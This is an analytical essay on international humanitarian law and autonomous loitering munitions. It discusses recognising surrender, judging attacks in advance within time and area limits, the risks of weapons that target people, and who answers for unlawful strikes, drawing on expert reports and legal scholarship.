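Wounds are harder to recognise because a badly injured soldier may still be fighting. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle from the war-crimes trial known as the Hostages Case. An infantryman entering a trench may therefore have to spare someone whom a pilot could lawfully attack. A munition's designer, however, decides months beforehand how much information will be available. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target should prevent an army from benefiting from a needlessly poor camera.

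A surrender also has to be carried out after it is recognised. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides the process into attempted surrender, processing and completed surrender. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project has invited Russian soldiers to surrender to drones, according to Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023). DroneXL (2026) describes an operation near Kharkiv in which Russian troops surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot, with no Ukrainian soldier in the engagement zone. Operators were probably watching through cameras, in which case people still recognised the surrender and decided what to do next. A munition that can only explode could not lead surrendering soldiers to safety, even if it did not attack them.

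### Three changes inside valid limits

Suppose the munition is 12 minutes into its authorised half-hour, inside its area, in good weather and with every instrument working.

**A soldier surrenders.** A member of the launcher's crew walks away from it with both hands raised. The munition isn't programmed to recognise surrender, but its orders forbid an attack when anyone on foot is within 150 metres of the target. This crude limit protects him if the munition's camera detects him. It doesn't protect him if he stays in the cab and waves a white cloth from the window, because he isn't on foot.

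An ambulance that enters the area doesn't match the target profile, so the munition probably won't attack it. But if the ambulance stops beside the launcher, a strike on the launcher could kill the patient and crew. The orders mention only people on foot, so the munition may still attack. A planner could add a rule against attacking when any other vehicle is close by, since a camera can detect a vehicle much more easily than it can identify an ambulance. The rule would also protect launchers parked beside ordinary lorries.

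Suppose the munition's orders had also allowed it to attack tanks, because one was blocking a road that the commander's troops needed. The troops have since taken another road, and the tank's crew has abandoned it. The tank's shape hasn't changed, and a cold engine could equally belong to a tank waiting in ambush. The tank no longer matters because the commander's plan has changed, which no sensor on the munition can detect, so a member of the commander's staff has to send an order to cancel.

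Most of the Stockholm experts seemed to think that a tank's military status never changes, which would let a commander judge it well in advance. But under Additional Protocol I, a lawful target must offer a definite advantage in "the circumstances ruling at the time". Even if the experts are right, proportionality depends on the tank's current value, because any expected harm to civilians is excessive if destroying the tank gains nothing.

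### Judging an attack before launch

If the munition can't make these judgements, the commander might make them beforehand. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The law requires people to judge an attack, but it doesn't fix how close to impact they must do so.
2. A commander can know well enough before launch how the weapon will behave in the chosen area.
3. Limits on time, area and target types keep the facts that the commander relied on true until the last possible strike.

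If all three hold, the commander can decide that any attack within the limits would be lawful, and that decision covers whichever attack the weapon then makes.

Governments disagree about how long before an attack these judgements can be made. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States and Britain accept judgements made well in advance if technology and circumstances allow. Others hold that a judgement stays valid only if someone makes it reasonably close to the attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe two underlying views. One is that the law regulates only effects, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. The other is that the law also requires people to make the evaluations. They conclude that the law gives no general answer. Practice offers some support for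 early judgement, since gunners cannot recall an artillery shell once they have fired it, although they do choose where to aim it.

*Knowledge* of the weapon is easier to secure. The Stockholm experts thought users should know what the weapon may attack, what triggers it, how the surroundings affect it, how they can intervene, how likely it is to make mistakes, and what affects whether the attack is lawful. They didn't all expect users to understand the programming. A commander could meet this standard for a well-tested munition used over farmland, but would find it much harder to meet for software that keeps learning after launch. Several of the experts considered such software unlawful in any use, though a few thought that learning, if tested, might make a weapon more reliable.

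The obvious objection concerns *changing facts*. The usual reply is that shorter missions leave less time for change. Suppose that events like the ambulance's arrival happen at random, on average once every four hours. The chance of at least one in *t* hours is:

*chance of a change = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 4)*

| Last look at the area | Flight time | Age of the information at the end | Chance of a change |
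|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4 hours | 4 hours | 63% |
| At launch | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 12% |
| At launch | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2% |
| 2 hours before launch | 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 46% |
| 2 hours before launch | 5 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes | 41% |

Limiting the flight time works well if someone has just looked at the area. If the last look was two hours before launch, cutting the flight from 30 minutes to five barely helps. A commander should therefore limit the age of the information as well as the flight time.

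However, soldiers often surrender because they expect an attack, so surrenders are likely to cluster in the minutes when a weapon is overhead rather than occur at random. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", with little opportunity for independent operation between release and impact, from those on a "long leash". A weapon on a very tight leash, such as an artillery shell, leaves hardly any time to surrender. Shortening a search to five minutes doesn't solve the problem, because soldiers still have enough time to surrender.

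The United States and some of the Stockholm experts also disagree about how many attacks one judgement can cover. The United States says that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. The experts replied that every shot is a new attack that requires a new legal assessment. This disagreement matters a good deal for a gun that fires all night, but little for a munition with one warhead.

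In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject what they call the Dutch approach, in which human control ends at the planning stage. They argue that it hardly helps with targets that appear after launch and is deeply problematic where civilians live. By default, they would have a person select each target or choose among those that a program suggests. Governments could agree on exceptions based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves. A supervised gun like Phalanx could qualify for an exception, but a weapon that attacks with no human involvement after activation never could.

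That last rule seems too strict for a brief search over open sea that a navy is watching, where the commander's information is recent and there may be no bystanders. The objection succeeds over a town, where people move too often, and a military vehicle may stop beside too many different things, for one judgement to cover the whole search.

### Weapons aimed at people

Weapons that target objects also kill people, including tank crews. But a crew that wants to surrender can climb out and walk away from the tank, and its members will no longer match the weapon's target profile. An infantryman cannot escape a weapon that targets people in this way, because he matches the profile of a person whatever he does.

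*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that in wars between uniformed armies, a machine can distinguish combatants largely by recognising uniforms. But many fighters don't wear them. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British non-profit Article 36, notes that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man digging beside a road could be burying a bomb or repairing a drain, and correctly identifying him as a man with a spade from sensor data doesn't establish which he is doing.

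Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He offers this to show that finding troops may be feasible, but says that recognising surrender is much harder. The rule would still match a soldier who had just laid a rifle at his feet and raised his hands. It would also match a farmer with a shotgun.

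The law also forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A weapon that hunts people for half an hour and can't detect surrender comes close to this in effect, even if nobody ordered it. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) lists attacks on people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender among the typical violations involving uncrewed systems.

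Better recognition could weaken this objection, and Bruun and colleagues report that some states and experts accept that machines might one day match or surpass people at it. It would not address the argument from human dignity, which Amoroso and Tamburrini also make, that only a person should decide to take a life. There is also a practical case, independent of dignity, for treating weapons that target people separately, as the Red Cross does in seeking to ban them. When the target is equipment, a commander can often replace a difficult judgement with a crude limit, such as holding fire when anyone is nearby, but can't use that limit when the targets are people.

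### Responsibility after a crash and after a strike

A Miami jury could divide responsibility for a fatal Tesla crash between the driver and the company, and California could suspend Cruise's permit, without having to find that anyone meant to hurt the victims.

An unlawful strike can make a state responsible and individuals criminally liable. Criminal liability normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn of an "accountability gap", because commanders, operators, manufacturers, programmers and reviewers could each point to their limited role and to the weapon's unpredictable behaviour. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* calls the gap serious and argues that adapting the existing rules won't close it.

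*Warfare* (2026) observes that a machine has no guilty mind, but that a person decided to use it and may be a better candidate for blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, under which commanders also have duties. The size of the gap in responsibility depends on what went wrong. The comparisons in this table are inferences.

| What went wrong | Who might answer for the strike | Closest road case |
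|---|---|---|
| A commander ordered a four-hour search over a town | The commander | A driver used a Level 2 feature where the maker advised against it |
| An operator saw the ambulance, had time to cancel and did nothing | The operator | A driver saw the hazard and didn't brake |
| A maker concealed that the munition misreads crane lorries | The maker, and any officials who knew | A maker misdescribed what its feature could do |
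| Everyone took proper care and the munition misread a lorry | Possibly no individual | The company may still have to pay or recall its cars |

The last row is the hardest. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an incident doesn't violate the law of war if nobody intended or foresaw what went wrong and the attacker took enough care. But once testers have measured a weapon's error rate, it is hard to claim that nobody foresaw its errors. At the medium threshold, they could predict about five misreadings in every 100 missions, though not which vehicles the weapon would misread.

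The commander should therefore count those expected mistakes when deciding whether to launch. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly argues that the possibility of hitting a heavy construction vehicle doesn't make an anti-tank weapon unlawful, but may make a particular use of it unlawful. If a commander weighs the risk properly and the weapon still kills a lorry driver, the commander may have committed no crime, and the driver's family may have nobody to hold responsible. A government could pay such families without requiring proof of individual fault, though compensation would not replace prosecuting a reckless commander.

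Either remedy requires evidence. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that lawful use depends on being able to trace a weapon's operation and effects to the people responsible. Unless the munition transmitted its data before it exploded, investigators may have only the commander's written limits and the remains of the target.
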